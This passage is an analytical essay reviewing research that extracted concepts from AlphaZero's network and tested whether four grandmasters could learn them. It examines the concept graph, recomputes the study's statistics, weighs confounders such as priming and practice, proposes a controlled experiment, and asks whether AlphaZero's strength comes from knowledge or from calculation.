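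People can make such exceptions too, if they consider them. The authors conjecture that human players learn which ideas are relevant to which kinds of position, and so may not consider an idea where it doesn't usually belong. At move 9, for example, a player is thinking about development and naturally asks which square suits the bishop best. AlphaZero may have formed different associations between positions and ideas.

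### A draw that a competitor would avoid

AlphaZero's objective also differs from a human player's. In the level endgame, it forces an immediate draw with 58...g4. One grandmaster considered this the worst practical choice, because White might have made a mistake if Black had played on.

If a human opponent would make a losing mistake in one out of ten such endgames, playing on would give Black an expected score of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the immediate draw. In training, AlphaZero plays against a copy of itself, and the chance of a mistake might be close to zero, so both choices would be worth about 0.5.

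Schut and colleagues describe this as the difference between optimal and competitive play. A human competitor can take advantage of an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. A grandmaster who rejects AlphaZero's move in a position like this one may have a different aim rather than a gap in knowledge.

This affects the search for concepts as well as the puzzles. Two drawn lines have about the same value, but the preprint's thresholds still accept the pair if AlphaZero's search visited one much more often than the other. A vector could therefore come from a choice between two equally good draws, and the resulting concept would be of no practical use to a person.

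### Linking new concepts to familiar ones

Schut's team also tried to interpret the new concepts by relating them to known ones. They built a graph that connects vectors for the discovered concepts with vectors for human-labelled concepts from Stockfish and the Strategic Test Suite. They kept 791 concepts after removing near-duplicates.

The links come from regressions on how strongly the concepts occur in the same positions. For example, suppose a new concept scores 1, 2 and 3 in three positions where space scores 2, 4 and 6. Each additional point of the new concept predicts two more points of space, so the outgoing link has a weight of 2. Each additional point of space predicts half a point more of the new concept, so the incoming link has a weight of 0.5. In the actual graph, the weights also depend on how often the two concepts occur together.

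The concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 has a positive outgoing link to White's space and a negative incoming link from it. Schut and colleagues explain that the plan increases White's space, which is easier when White has little of it. The push to b4 fits this explanation because it gains space.

The explanation needs the two links to describe different moments, though. In an ordinary regression between two quantities x and y, the slopes in the two directions are

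$$b_{y\mid x}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{var}(x)},\qquad b_{x\mid y}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

where cov is the covariance, which measures how x and y vary together, and var is the variance, which is always positive if a quantity varies at all. Both slopes therefore have the sign of the covariance. If one link is positive and the other negative, the signs must reflect something else, such as measuring space before the plan in one case and after it in the other. A reader commenting on *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* asked whether the incoming link stood for the plan and the outgoing link for its consequences, which is roughly what the authors' explanation requires.

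The same concept has positive links in both directions with the theme of recapture. Schut and colleagues suggest that the plan may be to recapture or gain material in later positions. White does recapture in the line with the queen sacrifice, but players recapture in almost any sharp line, so this link does little to distinguish the concept from others. It also leaves out the most striking feature of the two plans, which is that White gives material away.

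The graph is also very dense. With 791 concepts, there are 791 × 791 = 625,681 possible links, counting both directions and links from concepts to themselves. The graph contains 180,609 of them, or 29 percent, so each concept has on average about 228 outgoing links and as many incoming ones. If each concept had a 29 percent chance of a link to space and, independently, the same chance of a link to recapture, "related to space and recapture" would describe about 8 percent of the concepts, or about 66 of them.

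The weights narrow this down, but they reflect both how strongly concepts are related and how often they occur together. A weak relationship between concepts that often occur together may therefore receive the same weight as a strong one between concepts that rarely do. The labels are also imperfect. Vectors for Stockfish's concepts satisfied only about three quarters of the held-out comparisons on average, so a link to the vector labelled "space" may not be a link to space.

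Student networks trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the graph can help predict which concepts' positions will be useful for learning other concepts. But this doesn't show that a person can work out what a new concept is from the labels of the concepts linked to it.

### Whether the concepts can be named

Schut and colleagues say that these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. A sceptic could argue that they are difficult to label because the vector may group positions that are hard for people and rewarding for AlphaZero but have no idea in common.

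CheckRaiseMate, a FIDE Master (two ranks below grandmaster) who blogs on Lichess, was interested in the research but puzzled by its example. In the comments on *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, CheckRaiseMate could find no common theme in the positions with 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2. A pattern may exist even if one commentator can't see it, particularly if the idea is new, but the researchers had also acknowledged that the connection was unclear, after working with the full set of puzzles and AlphaZero's analysis.

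Another reader proposed the label "sacrificing material to create space around the enemy king for an attack". It fits the general character of the two lines, but not their details. In the first, the pawn on h6 already makes Black's king vulnerable before White gives up the queen. In the second, the pawn that White gives up on b4 had been sheltering White's own king. The label also does little to help a player choose the quiet moves that solve the puzzles.

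The same reader thought that names such as "pin" and "isolated pawn" make chess concepts much easier to teach. A pin is an attack on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Someone who knows this definition can check any position for pins. A name for AlphaZero's concept would need a similar definition to be useful, since a name attached only to the same four puzzles wouldn't help a player with the fifth.

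The writer of the Lichess post replied that the concept is a kind of mixture of the easier concepts in the graph. This may be right, and a new combination of old ideas could still be valuable. But calling the concept a mixture is only informative if we know which concepts it combines and how, and we can't determine either from a graph with hundreds of links. The writer also doubted that unfamiliar concepts were the main reason the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves, and suspected that they had calculated less well.

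The layers the team searched may be part of the problem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that, in a different chess network, human concepts can be read with 80 to 85 percent accuracy from the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent from deeper ones. That network plays at an Elo rating of 2750 in ordinary chess, but much closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Some of its knowledge therefore seems to depend on familiar arrangements, and a concept like that could have too many exceptions to describe briefly.

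Schut's team took their vectors from AlphaZero's late layers, where its concepts might have moved away from human ones in the same way. But at layer 19, their vectors for the Strategic Test Suite themes still satisfied 92 percent of held-out comparisons. The late layers evidently retain much that people can name, so depth alone doesn't explain why the discovered concepts are so hard to describe.

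A description can also be tested directly. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored an explanation of a chess move by how well the motif it described generalised to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly because they often commented on superficial features of the board. The researchers then introduced BinProp, a method in which the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another. BinProp nearly tripled the average score without further training, and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

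BinProp compares lines of play, as Schut's team did, but produces words instead of a vector. It would be worth trying on AlphaZero's puzzles. A description written from the positions with 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 could count as a useful name for the concept if it helped to pick out 24.Bb3 and 22...Bc6 better than descriptions written from unrelated puzzles did. If it failed, we still wouldn't know whether the positions had no common idea or the language model couldn't describe the idea they shared.

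## Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to test whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts, since people can learn a concept that has no name. The players tried puzzles based on several concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four solved a larger share of the new puzzles, which is fairly good evidence that something changed between the two tests. But the study had no control group, so it can't show that the players improved because they had learned the concepts.

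### The players and the three phases

In the preprint, the team thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik and Gukesh have won the classical world championship, Hou the women's and Vachier-Lagrave the blitz. The published scores are anonymous. Schut gives only a range for each player's Elo rating, between 2700 and 2800 for three of them and between 2600 and 2700 for the fourth.

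The players worked at home, in their own time. In phase 1, the team asked them to spend two hours on a set of puzzles. For each position, they gave a move or a ranked list of candidate moves and wrote down their thoughts. They knew that the side to move might be better, equal or worse, and that the solution might require calculation or a general plan. In phase 2, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles. In phase 3, they had two hours for a set of new puzzles.

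Three of the players received three concepts each and the other received four, with four puzzles per concept in each set. Most players had two hours for 12 puzzles, or ten minutes per puzzle, while the player with 16 had seven and a half minutes. Phase 2 allowed five minutes or less per puzzle. The article's count of 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster includes the first set twice, because the players solved it in phase 1 and studied it in phase 2. Each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

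In phase 2, the team showed the players AlphaZero's moves without any explanation in words, because a method for generating descriptions could have introduced its own errors. For each position, they ran AlphaZero's search for up to 10,000 simulations, compared with 800 during its training, and showed the players the most visited line, along with AlphaZero's second and third choices near the start of that line.

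Schut and colleagues compare this to how coaches teach with themed puzzles. But a coach usually announces the theme, while the grandmasters saw no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept.

The team tested each concept on only one player. They couldn't tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn, so they preferred to try 13 concepts once rather than three or four concepts four times. The disadvantage is that the data can't separate the concept's effect on a score from the player's. Schut writes that they tested only 10 percent of the concepts they had found, which implies a total of about 130.

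### Choosing and scoring the puzzles

Every puzzle was a prototype of its concept, but the team screened the prototypes before giving them to the players. They had AlphaZero play against itself from each position and kept the position only if the results agreed with the value it had predicted. They also required the final network to choose a different move from a checkpoint from step 512,000 that was 75 Elo points weaker. They rejected positions in which the predicted result changed along AlphaZero's lines of play, since this suggested the search had been too short to be reliable. Finally, they removed trivial positions by hand, such as endgames found in a tablebase, a database of positions that computers have solved completely.

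This screening makes it likely that AlphaZero's move is good, but other moves may be good too. The team did not require AlphaZero's move to beat the alternatives by a minimum margin. Schut explains that the value estimates are noisy, and that such a rule would have favoured tactical puzzles over strategic ones. This is a sensible way to find interesting positions, but it makes the scoring harsh. If AlphaZero values its own move at 0.20 and another at 0.18, a grandmaster who chose the other move would lose only about one point in a hundred games, but would have scored the same as one who blundered a queen.

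A player got credit for choosing AlphaZero's move unless the player's comments contained incorrect reasoning. This rule prevents some lucky guesses from counting, but it could also exaggerate the improvement. In phase 2, the players saw how AlphaZero's plans continue, so they may have become better at giving the reasons the researchers were looking for, even where they would have chosen the same move anyway.

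The team divided the puzzles at random between phases 1 and 3. With many puzzles, the two sets would be about equally difficult. With only four in each, they can differ a lot. Suppose a player can solve exactly two of a concept's eight puzzles and learns nothing from the lesson. The chance that both are in the second set is

$$\binom{4}{2}\Big/\binom{8}{2}=\frac{6}{28}\approx 0.21$$

so about one time in five, the player would go from 0/4 to 2/4 by luck. That is exactly the improvement on the concept behind 9.Bg5, which led Schut and colleagues to speculate that people can learn it. The result for one concept says very little by itself, and any case for learning has to rest on all 13.

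### The scores

The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it:

| Grandmaster | Concepts studied | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
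| All | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The changes for the last two players differ slightly from the article's +16 and +6. The +16 differs only because of rounding. The +6 fits a final score of 7/16 rather than 7/15, and Schut gives this player's final score as 44 percent, which is also 7/16. The team may have removed a puzzle without updating the percentage. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

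Grandmaster 1 accounts for five of the 11 additional solutions. The players' final scores were fairly similar, between 42 and 58 percent, but their initial scores ranged from 0 to 38 percent, so the differences in improvement come mostly from their phase 1 scores. Schut notes that stronger players did not improve more, but four players are too few to show such a relationship.

The phase 1 scores also give some evidence about whether the concepts were new to the players. Before the lesson, three of the four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more than 20 percent of the time, which was the limit for student networks. They could already find some of AlphaZero's moves, but this doesn't show that they knew the concepts, because they may have found those moves by calculation.

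The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues take this to suggest that people could learn most of the concepts. The counts don't show that some concepts were easier to learn than others, though, because we would expect almost the same counts if all were equally easy. If every answer had a 25 percent chance of being right before the lesson and a 47 percent chance after it, whatever the concept, then with four puzzles in each set we would expect an improvement on 8.1 concepts, no change on 3.0 and a decline on 1.9.

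The two concepts on which players' performance declined may therefore have been no harder to learn than the other 11. We would also expect these results if the players had learned one general lesson that helped equally with every puzzle.

### How much the statistics support

The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept (11 additional solutions across 13 concepts). Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the improvement statistically significant. The standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary by chance if the study were repeated, should be much larger.

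We can check this without seeing the individual results, because a player can only solve a whole number of puzzles. The 13 changes must include eight positive numbers, three zeros and two negative numbers, and they must add up to 11. The least spread-out possibility is five changes of +2, three of +1, three of 0 and two of −1. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{13\times 12}\sum_{i=1}^{13}(x_i-0.846)^2}=\sqrt{\frac{15.69}{156}}\approx 0.32$$

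where the x are the changes. Every other possibility gives a larger number, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32.

Schut repeats the figure of 0.12 in the thesis without giving the calculation, and the team can't release individual answers because of data privacy. Somebody may have forgotten to take a square root, but this is only a guess. A slightly more uneven set of changes would give a squared standard error of about 0.12, and so a standard error of about 0.35.

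With a standard error of 0.32, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average improvement runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept, compared with about 0.6 to 1.1 using the reported figure. A t-test using the standard error of 0.32 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so if there were no real improvement, an average at least this far from zero would occur about 2 percent of the time. The improvement is still statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with the published figure, and the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

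The t-test assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for 13 small whole numbers. A sign test avoids this assumption by using only the direction of each change. It leaves out the three concepts with no change, and the players improved on eight of the other ten. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of 112/1,024, or about 0.11. This is not significant, though the sign test doesn't account for some improvements being larger than one puzzle.

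Another approach is to pool all the answers and use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a random division of the 37 correct answers between the two phases would be at least as uneven as 13 and 24. This p-value is about 0.024. Because the team assigned the puzzles at random, the test is a reasonable check on whether the second set happened to contain easier puzzles.

The pooled test treats the 103 answers as independent, but they come from only four people and 13 concepts. If one player was tired during phase 1, a dozen answers could be worse for the same reason. We therefore can't use the test to predict how other grandmasters would do. The result also depends heavily on grandmaster 1. The other three went from 13/40 to 19/39, which gives a p-value of about 0.17. We can also count players instead of answers. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each had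 an even chance of improving or declining.

Together, these tests make it more likely than not that the scores rose for some reason other than luck, but they don't establish it firmly. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They call it a "preliminary human study" in another version of the abstract. But they also write that the experiment shows that teaching machine-discovered concepts is possible at the highest human level, which is a stronger claim than four players and an uncertain p-value can support.

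### Other reasons the scores might have risen

A larger study of the same kind would reduce the role of luck but would not show why the scores rose. Everyone took the tests in the same order, so anything that changes between a first and second test could explain the rise.

Schut lists uneven difficulty as a possible confounder, since the screening could not make all the puzzles equally hard or good. The random split solves much of this problem because it doesn't systematically favour either phase. It can still make the second set easier by chance, but the p-values above account for this at least roughly. Uneven difficulty is therefore a better explanation for a surprising result on one concept than for the overall improvement.

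Priming is harder to dismiss. The paper acknowledges that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. A grandmaster hesitating between a natural developing move and a strange retreat would probably choose the natural move in phase 1. After seeing a dozen solutions, many of them strange, the same player might choose the retreat without understanding it any better. This approach would succeed more often because the screening kept only positions in which even a very strong earlier version of AlphaZero chose a move other than the solution.

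The authors reply that top players routinely search for nonobvious ideas, so the lesson should prime them less than it would weaker players. This is a good reason to doubt that the lesson changed how they searched, but it may still have affected which moves they chose. Strong players consider many strange moves and reject most of them, usually correctly in ordinary games. Phase 2 showed them that strange moves were correct unusually often in these puzzles. The scoring rule guards against this to some extent, since a player who picked the retreat only because it looked strange might give poor reasons for it.

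Schut reports that in phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and received no credit. Schut suggests that they may have learned the concept but still trusted familiar strategies more. If so, the scores underestimate what they learned. But players may also have mentioned AlphaZero's move without choosing it in phase 1. Comparing how often this happened in the two phases would show whether AlphaZero's ideas occurred to the players more often after the lesson, or whether the players had only become more willing to choose them.

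Practice could also have raised the later scores by making the grandmasters better at this particular test, in which they had about ten minutes per position and no hint about whether to attack, defend or manoeuvre. A player who spent half an hour on the first puzzle in phase 1 would probably divide the time differently in phase 3. Two more hours of puzzles are unlikely to have made them better at chess itself, because they have solved puzzles since childhood. On the other hand, fatigue from five hours of difficult puzzles could have lowered the later scores.

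The most serious alternative explanation is that the players learned something about AlphaZero's general style. Schut acknowledges that the study did not measure whether the players improved on a concept they had not studied, and that they may have learned to look for the kinds of patterns a chess engine would consider. Schut doubts that this effect was large, because top players already work extensively with engines.

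That reply is convincing for habits that all engines share, which the players must have known well, but less so for habits more characteristic of AlphaZero, such as putting less emphasis on material and switching readily between the two sides of the board. A player could learn either habit from the solutions in phase 2 and use it on puzzles from any concept. Kramnik co-authored McGrath's study of AlphaZero, so at least one of the grandmasters named in the preprint already knew AlphaZero's play unusually well, but the others may have had more to learn.

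The lesson format probably made a general rule easier to learn than a specific concept. The players saw 12 unlabelled puzzles from three concepts. If the puzzles were in mixed order, there were 5,775 ways to sort them into three groups of four. Noticing that many of the 12 solutions put activity before material is much easier than finding the groups and working out what distinguishes them. The student networks had an easier task because each trained on the prototypes of a single concept.

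Schut also argues that general learning would still be a good outcome, because engines play at a superhuman level. That holds for the players, but it would change what the study shows. If they learned AlphaZero's general style, any collection of difficult positions from its games might have taught them just as much. In that case, the concept vectors and the filters for teachability and novelty would have contributed nothing to the improvement. Agreeing with AlphaZero more often also doesn't always help against human opponents, as the early draw with 58...g4 shows.

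### The missing control group

The experiment with networks included control students, but the experiment with grandmasters had no control group. This is the study's most important omission, because a single control group would account for priming, practice and general learning. Its players would take the same tests and also spend an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions, but to positions unrelated to the concepts in the tests. They would get just as much practice and see just as many strange moves. If they improved less than the other players, the difference would have to come from chance or from something specific to the positions the other players studied.

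For example, suppose the control players also started at 25 percent. If they reached 45 percent after the lesson, only two points of the study's gain of 22 percentage points would be specific to the concepts. If they reached 30 percent, 17 would be specific to them. The published scores are equally compatible with both results.

The control positions would have to pass the same screening as the prototypes. Otherwise they would probably be easier and less surprising, and the control group might improve less only because its lesson was less instructive. The control positions should also come from different games than the test puzzles, because recognising a similar pawn structure could otherwise look like learning.

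A separate control group would have required more grandmasters, who have little time, but the team could have obtained some of the same information from the four they had. Since each player studied different concepts, grandmaster 1 could also have solved puzzles from grandmaster 2's concepts in both tests. At ten minutes per puzzle, adding four of these to each test would have taken 80 minutes. If grandmaster 1 had improved as much on these puzzles as on the others, the improvement would probably have come from something general rather than from the particular concepts studied.

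### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No replication or larger study with grandmasters appears to have been published by December 2026. Schut's 2025 thesis discusses the limitations in more detail, but its results come from the same four players.

A better experiment would use each group of players as the other's control. Half of the players would study concept A and the other half would study an unrelated concept B, but everyone would be tested on both concepts before and after the lesson. If each group improved by two puzzles on the concept it studied and by one puzzle on the other, then one puzzle of the improvement would be general and the other would be specific to the concept. It wouldn't matter if A were harder than B, because both groups would take the same tests.

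Two more groups would help explain the general part of the improvement. One would study random AlphaZero positions that had passed the screening, to show whether prototypes are better teaching material than other difficult positions. The other would take both tests without a lesson, to measure the effect of practice. The researchers should also swap the puzzle sets, so that each puzzle comes before the lesson for half the players and after it for the rest. Whoever marks the players' reasoning should not know which group or phase an answer comes from.

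The tests should include positions that resemble the concept's prototypes but in which the natural move is best. A player who has only become more willing to play strange moves would do worse on these positions after the lesson, while one who has learned the concept should know that it doesn't apply. This would test for priming more directly than asking whether experienced players are susceptible to it.

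A second test about a month later, with new puzzles, would show whether the improvement lasts. Any temporary inclination to play sacrifices and odd retreats should have faded by then. The grandmasters would still remember some general lessons, so the delayed test needs the same comparison between the groups.

A test should measure more than whether the players agree with AlphaZero's first move. A strong engine could estimate how much worse each player's move is than the best one, which would distinguish good alternatives from blunders. The players could also continue from the test positions against opponents of similar strength. This would show whether they can carry out the plan as well as start it, and whether the concept helps them win games. If agreement improved but these measures did not, that would suggest the players had learned to predict AlphaZero rather than to play better.

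Such an experiment would need many more people. Suppose the final scores were 30 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, each group would need about 93 independent answers, or eight players with 12 puzzles each. Detecting a difference between 40 and 50 percent would take about 390 answers, or 33 players, per group. The real numbers would be higher because answers from the same player are not independent.

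There are too few world champions for this, so most participants would have to be ordinary grandmasters or international masters, the rank just below grandmaster. Schut and colleagues restricted their study to top players because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could acquire concepts beyond it. They add that other players may need a different kind of teaching. Ordinary grandmasters might also learn ideas that the best players already know. Still, testing them could show whether people learn specific concepts from prototypes, and a few elite players could take the first test to check whether those concepts are new to them too.

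The lesson could also be better. The paper suggests giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. A grandmaster who prefers 9.Be3 could then play it and see how AlphaZero responds, instead of inferring what was wrong with it from a few printed lines. The control players would need the same opportunity, since exploring any position with AlphaZero for an hour would probably teach a strong player something.

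## Knowledge or calculation: what makes AlphaZero better than people

Schut and colleagues name three sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. The last two can in principle be taught, but computing power can't, because a grandmaster can't learn to examine 80,000 positions a second as AlphaZero does.

New knowledge is hard to distinguish from a new use of old knowledge. AlphaZero's 9.Bg5 provokes a pawn move and prepares a queen sacrifice. Players have long known both ideas, so the combination could count as either, and it matters little which we choose. The difference between knowledge and calculation matters more. If AlphaZero's moves are better only because it sees further ahead, studying them won't help a grandmaster find similar moves.

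One way to separate knowledge from calculation is to fix the number of positions a player examines before choosing a move. Knowledge is whatever improves the choice without increasing that number, while calculation improves it by examining more positions. Under this definition, it doesn't matter where the knowledge came from. AlphaZero's network learned by imitating the results of its own searches, so much of its knowledge began as calculation. Similarly, a human player may recognise a won endgame at a glance because somebody once analysed it move by move.

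The argument that the grandmasters received knowledge then needs three premises:

1. A concept vector describes AlphaZero's network, not its search.
2. The network's judgement is already strong without search.
3. A person can use that judgement without the machine's calculation.

### The part that search plays in the concepts

Scoring a position with a concept vector takes no search, but choosing a move with one requires looking ahead. The vector has to separate the lines the search chose from those it rejected. These lines start from the same position, so that position's score can't show which move is better. A player has to picture at least the positions one move ahead, and later ones if the lines tie at first, as the inequalities allow.

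The student networks are better evidence for the first premise. A student played without search, so it examined one position per decision both before and after its lesson, but its moves matched AlphaZero's more often afterwards. Under the definition above, it had gained knowledge, though not necessarily knowledge of the concept.

Both the correct answers to the grandmasters' puzzles and the lines the players studied came from AlphaZero's search. Schut's team don't report how often the network alone would have solved the puzzles. The network's judgement was enough to find 9.Bg5 if it already ranked the move first, but if the move ranked first only after thousands of simulations, AlphaZero needed the search to find it.

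AlphaZero's code is proprietary, so outsiders can't check this directly. But the team published the puzzles, and anyone could try them on the open-source Leela Chess Zero with its search turned off. A high score would show that a network's judgement can be enough to solve them.

### How well networks play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much strength AlphaZero and Leela lose without search. Playing by policy alone means choosing the network's most probable move. Playing by value alone means evaluating the position after every legal move, typically about 30 of them, and choosing the best. The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament between the programs, with the share of 10,000 puzzles solved in brackets:

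| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy is rated 693 Elo points below the version with 400 simulations. By the standard Elo formula, it would score about 2 points in 100 games against that version. Most of AlphaZero's advantage over its own policy therefore comes from calculation.

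Better judgement can replace much of that calculation, though. Leela's value network, looking only one move ahead, comes within 52 points of AlphaZero using 400 simulations. But Leela's network is also much larger, so it does more arithmetic on each position.

The tournament has its own rating scale, so we can't use these ratings to judge whether AlphaZero's network alone is stronger than a grandmaster. It may well be weaker, but it could still have something to teach, because a weaker player can understand a particular kind of position better than a stronger one does.

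Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Generating the training data took Stockfish the equivalent of 24 years on a single machine. The network had 270 million parameters and scored 2299 in the tournament. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached 2895, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish helped a little by choosing the move when the network's top five moves all seemed almost certain to win.

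Strong players who studied the network's games noticed that it often gave up material for a long-term advantage. In one game it played a bishop to g5, Black weakened the king's position by attacking the bishop with a pawn (17.Bg5 f6), and the bishop retreated. This is the same kind of provocation as AlphaZero's 9.Bg5, and the network played it without search. However, most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder, the kind of mistake that calculation prevents.

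Later networks also show good judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that recognises a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break down. The network finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as a draw. Reaching this verdict by calculation is slow, because the stronger side can manoeuvre for a long time before it becomes clear that nothing works.

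But the best programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the ratings above. The second premise is true of chess networks in general, but AlphaZero's network is a weaker example than newer ones.

### Dependence on familiar positions

A network's judgement may be reliable only in familiar kinds of position. Ruoss's team tested their smallest transformer, with 9 million parameters, on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960. Its rating against other programs was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings come from different pools of games, so the gap is only approximate.

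In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found a similar weakness in a network with 270 million parameters. They entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished 88 points above the average of the six players in ordinary chess, but 110 points below the average in Chess960.

On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, the same network had almost equal ratings in the two games, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position, while people rely on memorised openings and patterns. If they are right, shuffling the pieces takes away some of a human player's knowledge too.

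A network can therefore depend on patterns and still have knowledge. But this dependence limits what a few puzzles can teach. A grandmaster who learns an idea from positions with one pawn structure may not know whether it works with another, and would have to calculate to find out.

### Calculation inside the network

A network that plays without search may still calculate. It processes a position in layers, so its early layers could compute a threat and its later layers the reply. Ruoss and colleagues found some support for this when they compared networks of equal size but different depth. Networks with 8 layers solved 79.5 percent of a set of puzzles, compared with 54.7 percent for those with 2. But networks with 4 layers solved only 40.5 percent, and those with 32 did no better than those with 8.

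Lin, Jin and colleagues found more direct evidence in one of Leela's networks (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). One of its internal features marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, and this description was correct 98.3 percent of the time when the feature was active. They also observed the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024, in which a network uses information about later moves to choose its current one.

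In one position that Lin's team studied, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Without search, the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8 percent. When the team changed the activations to indicate that a black rook was defending h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 percent. The network's choice therefore depends partly on whether Black could recapture, which is a simple calculation.

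This internal calculation is unreliable. Removing a white pawn on g2 that has no bearing on the checkmate raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7 percent. A search only one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn.

AlphaZero's network has an older design than these transformers and may calculate less or differently. But if it calculates internally, the first premise is much weaker. A vector from layer 19 could indicate that a particular tactic works because the earlier layers have already checked it. A person who wanted to use the concept would then have to check the tactic at the board.

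### Moves that depend on a deep tactic

The third premise is the most doubtful, because some of AlphaZero's moves are good only if a tactic works several moves later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves White's queen to the corner (31.Qa1) to make it more active. Black can then attack on the kingside with 31...f4. White answers by giving up a knight with 33.Ne6 and following with 34.Bh3, the seventh move of the line, counting both players' moves.

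The grandmaster did not choose 31.Qa1, and later admitted worrying about keeping the queens on the board because of f4. A player who learned only that the queen can become active from the corner might lose quickly in a similar position where the knight sacrifice fails. Schut and colleagues use the puzzle to show how AlphaZero's greater computing capacity lets it play moves that seem risky to people. They accept that some concepts may be inherently hard for people to learn, partly because people can calculate less.

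Other puzzles support the premise. In one, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop on h7, but the attack leads only to a draw. AlphaZero plays the quiet pawn move 18.f3 and keeps its advantage. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that Black has no way to break through, so White will be much better after gaining control of c5 and e5. This reasoning takes less calculation than working out the sacrifice.

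The grandmaster also described AlphaZero's play here as "within [the] human perspective". This points to a difficulty in searching for superhuman knowledge. Ideas that need little calculation are the easiest for people to use, but they are also the most likely to have been discovered by people already.

9.Bg5 falls between knowledge and calculation. The queen sacrifice takes a lot of calculation, but after studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster gave the simpler reason that a black pawn on h6 gives White a target for advancing a pawn to g5. A player could use this idea in other positions without calculating the sacrifice.

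The grandmasters solved the puzzles in the final test without AlphaZero's search, so any improvement had to come from their own knowledge or calculation. The two are hard to separate because good players use knowledge to decide what to calculate. Schut's team compare AlphaZero's policy to a player's candidate moves, the few moves that seem worth examining.

Suppose a player has time to examine three candidate moves, and AlphaZero's move would be the fifth to come to mind, so the player will miss it. If studying AlphaZero's lines makes that move the second to come to mind, the player may find it without calculating more, and has gained knowledge. Another player might respond to the same lesson by examining six candidates instead of three. Both would solve more puzzles, but the latter player would do so by calculating more.

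The published results don't show whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts or found its moves by calculation. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's 21.Nc5 only after a long analysis that included four other moves. The move was correct, but finding it this way is little evidence that the grandmaster had learned a concept.

The closest example to a transfer of knowledge comes from the final test of the grandmaster who had studied 9.Bg5. In one new puzzle, this player found both 22...Bc6 and the idea behind it, which is to improve the bishop and discourage White from advancing a pawn to f4. But we don't know how much the player calculated, or whether they would have found the move before the lesson.

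### A case that would decide the matter

A convincing test would give players too little time to calculate much, such as 30 seconds per position instead of about ten minutes. Players would have the same limit before and after the lesson, and would say which moves and replies they had considered. The test would also need a control group, which the original study lacked.

Suppose the grandmaster who studied 9.Bg5 used to miss moves of this kind. After the lesson, in a position from an unrelated game, the player quickly moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and explains that the pawn will become a target, without considering more moves or looking further ahead than before. If this happened regularly, the player would have learned an idea from AlphaZero that works without AlphaZero's calculation. An improvement that appeared only when the player had ten minutes to think would more likely have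 come from calculating more.

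## Other attempts to learn from systems that surpass people

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study learned from the network's moves without seeing its internals. The researchers used concept vectors only to choose which positions to show them. Chess and Go players have studied strong programs' moves for years without this help in choosing positions. Their gains are the baseline for judging whether examining a network's internals is worthwhile.

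### Learning from moves alone

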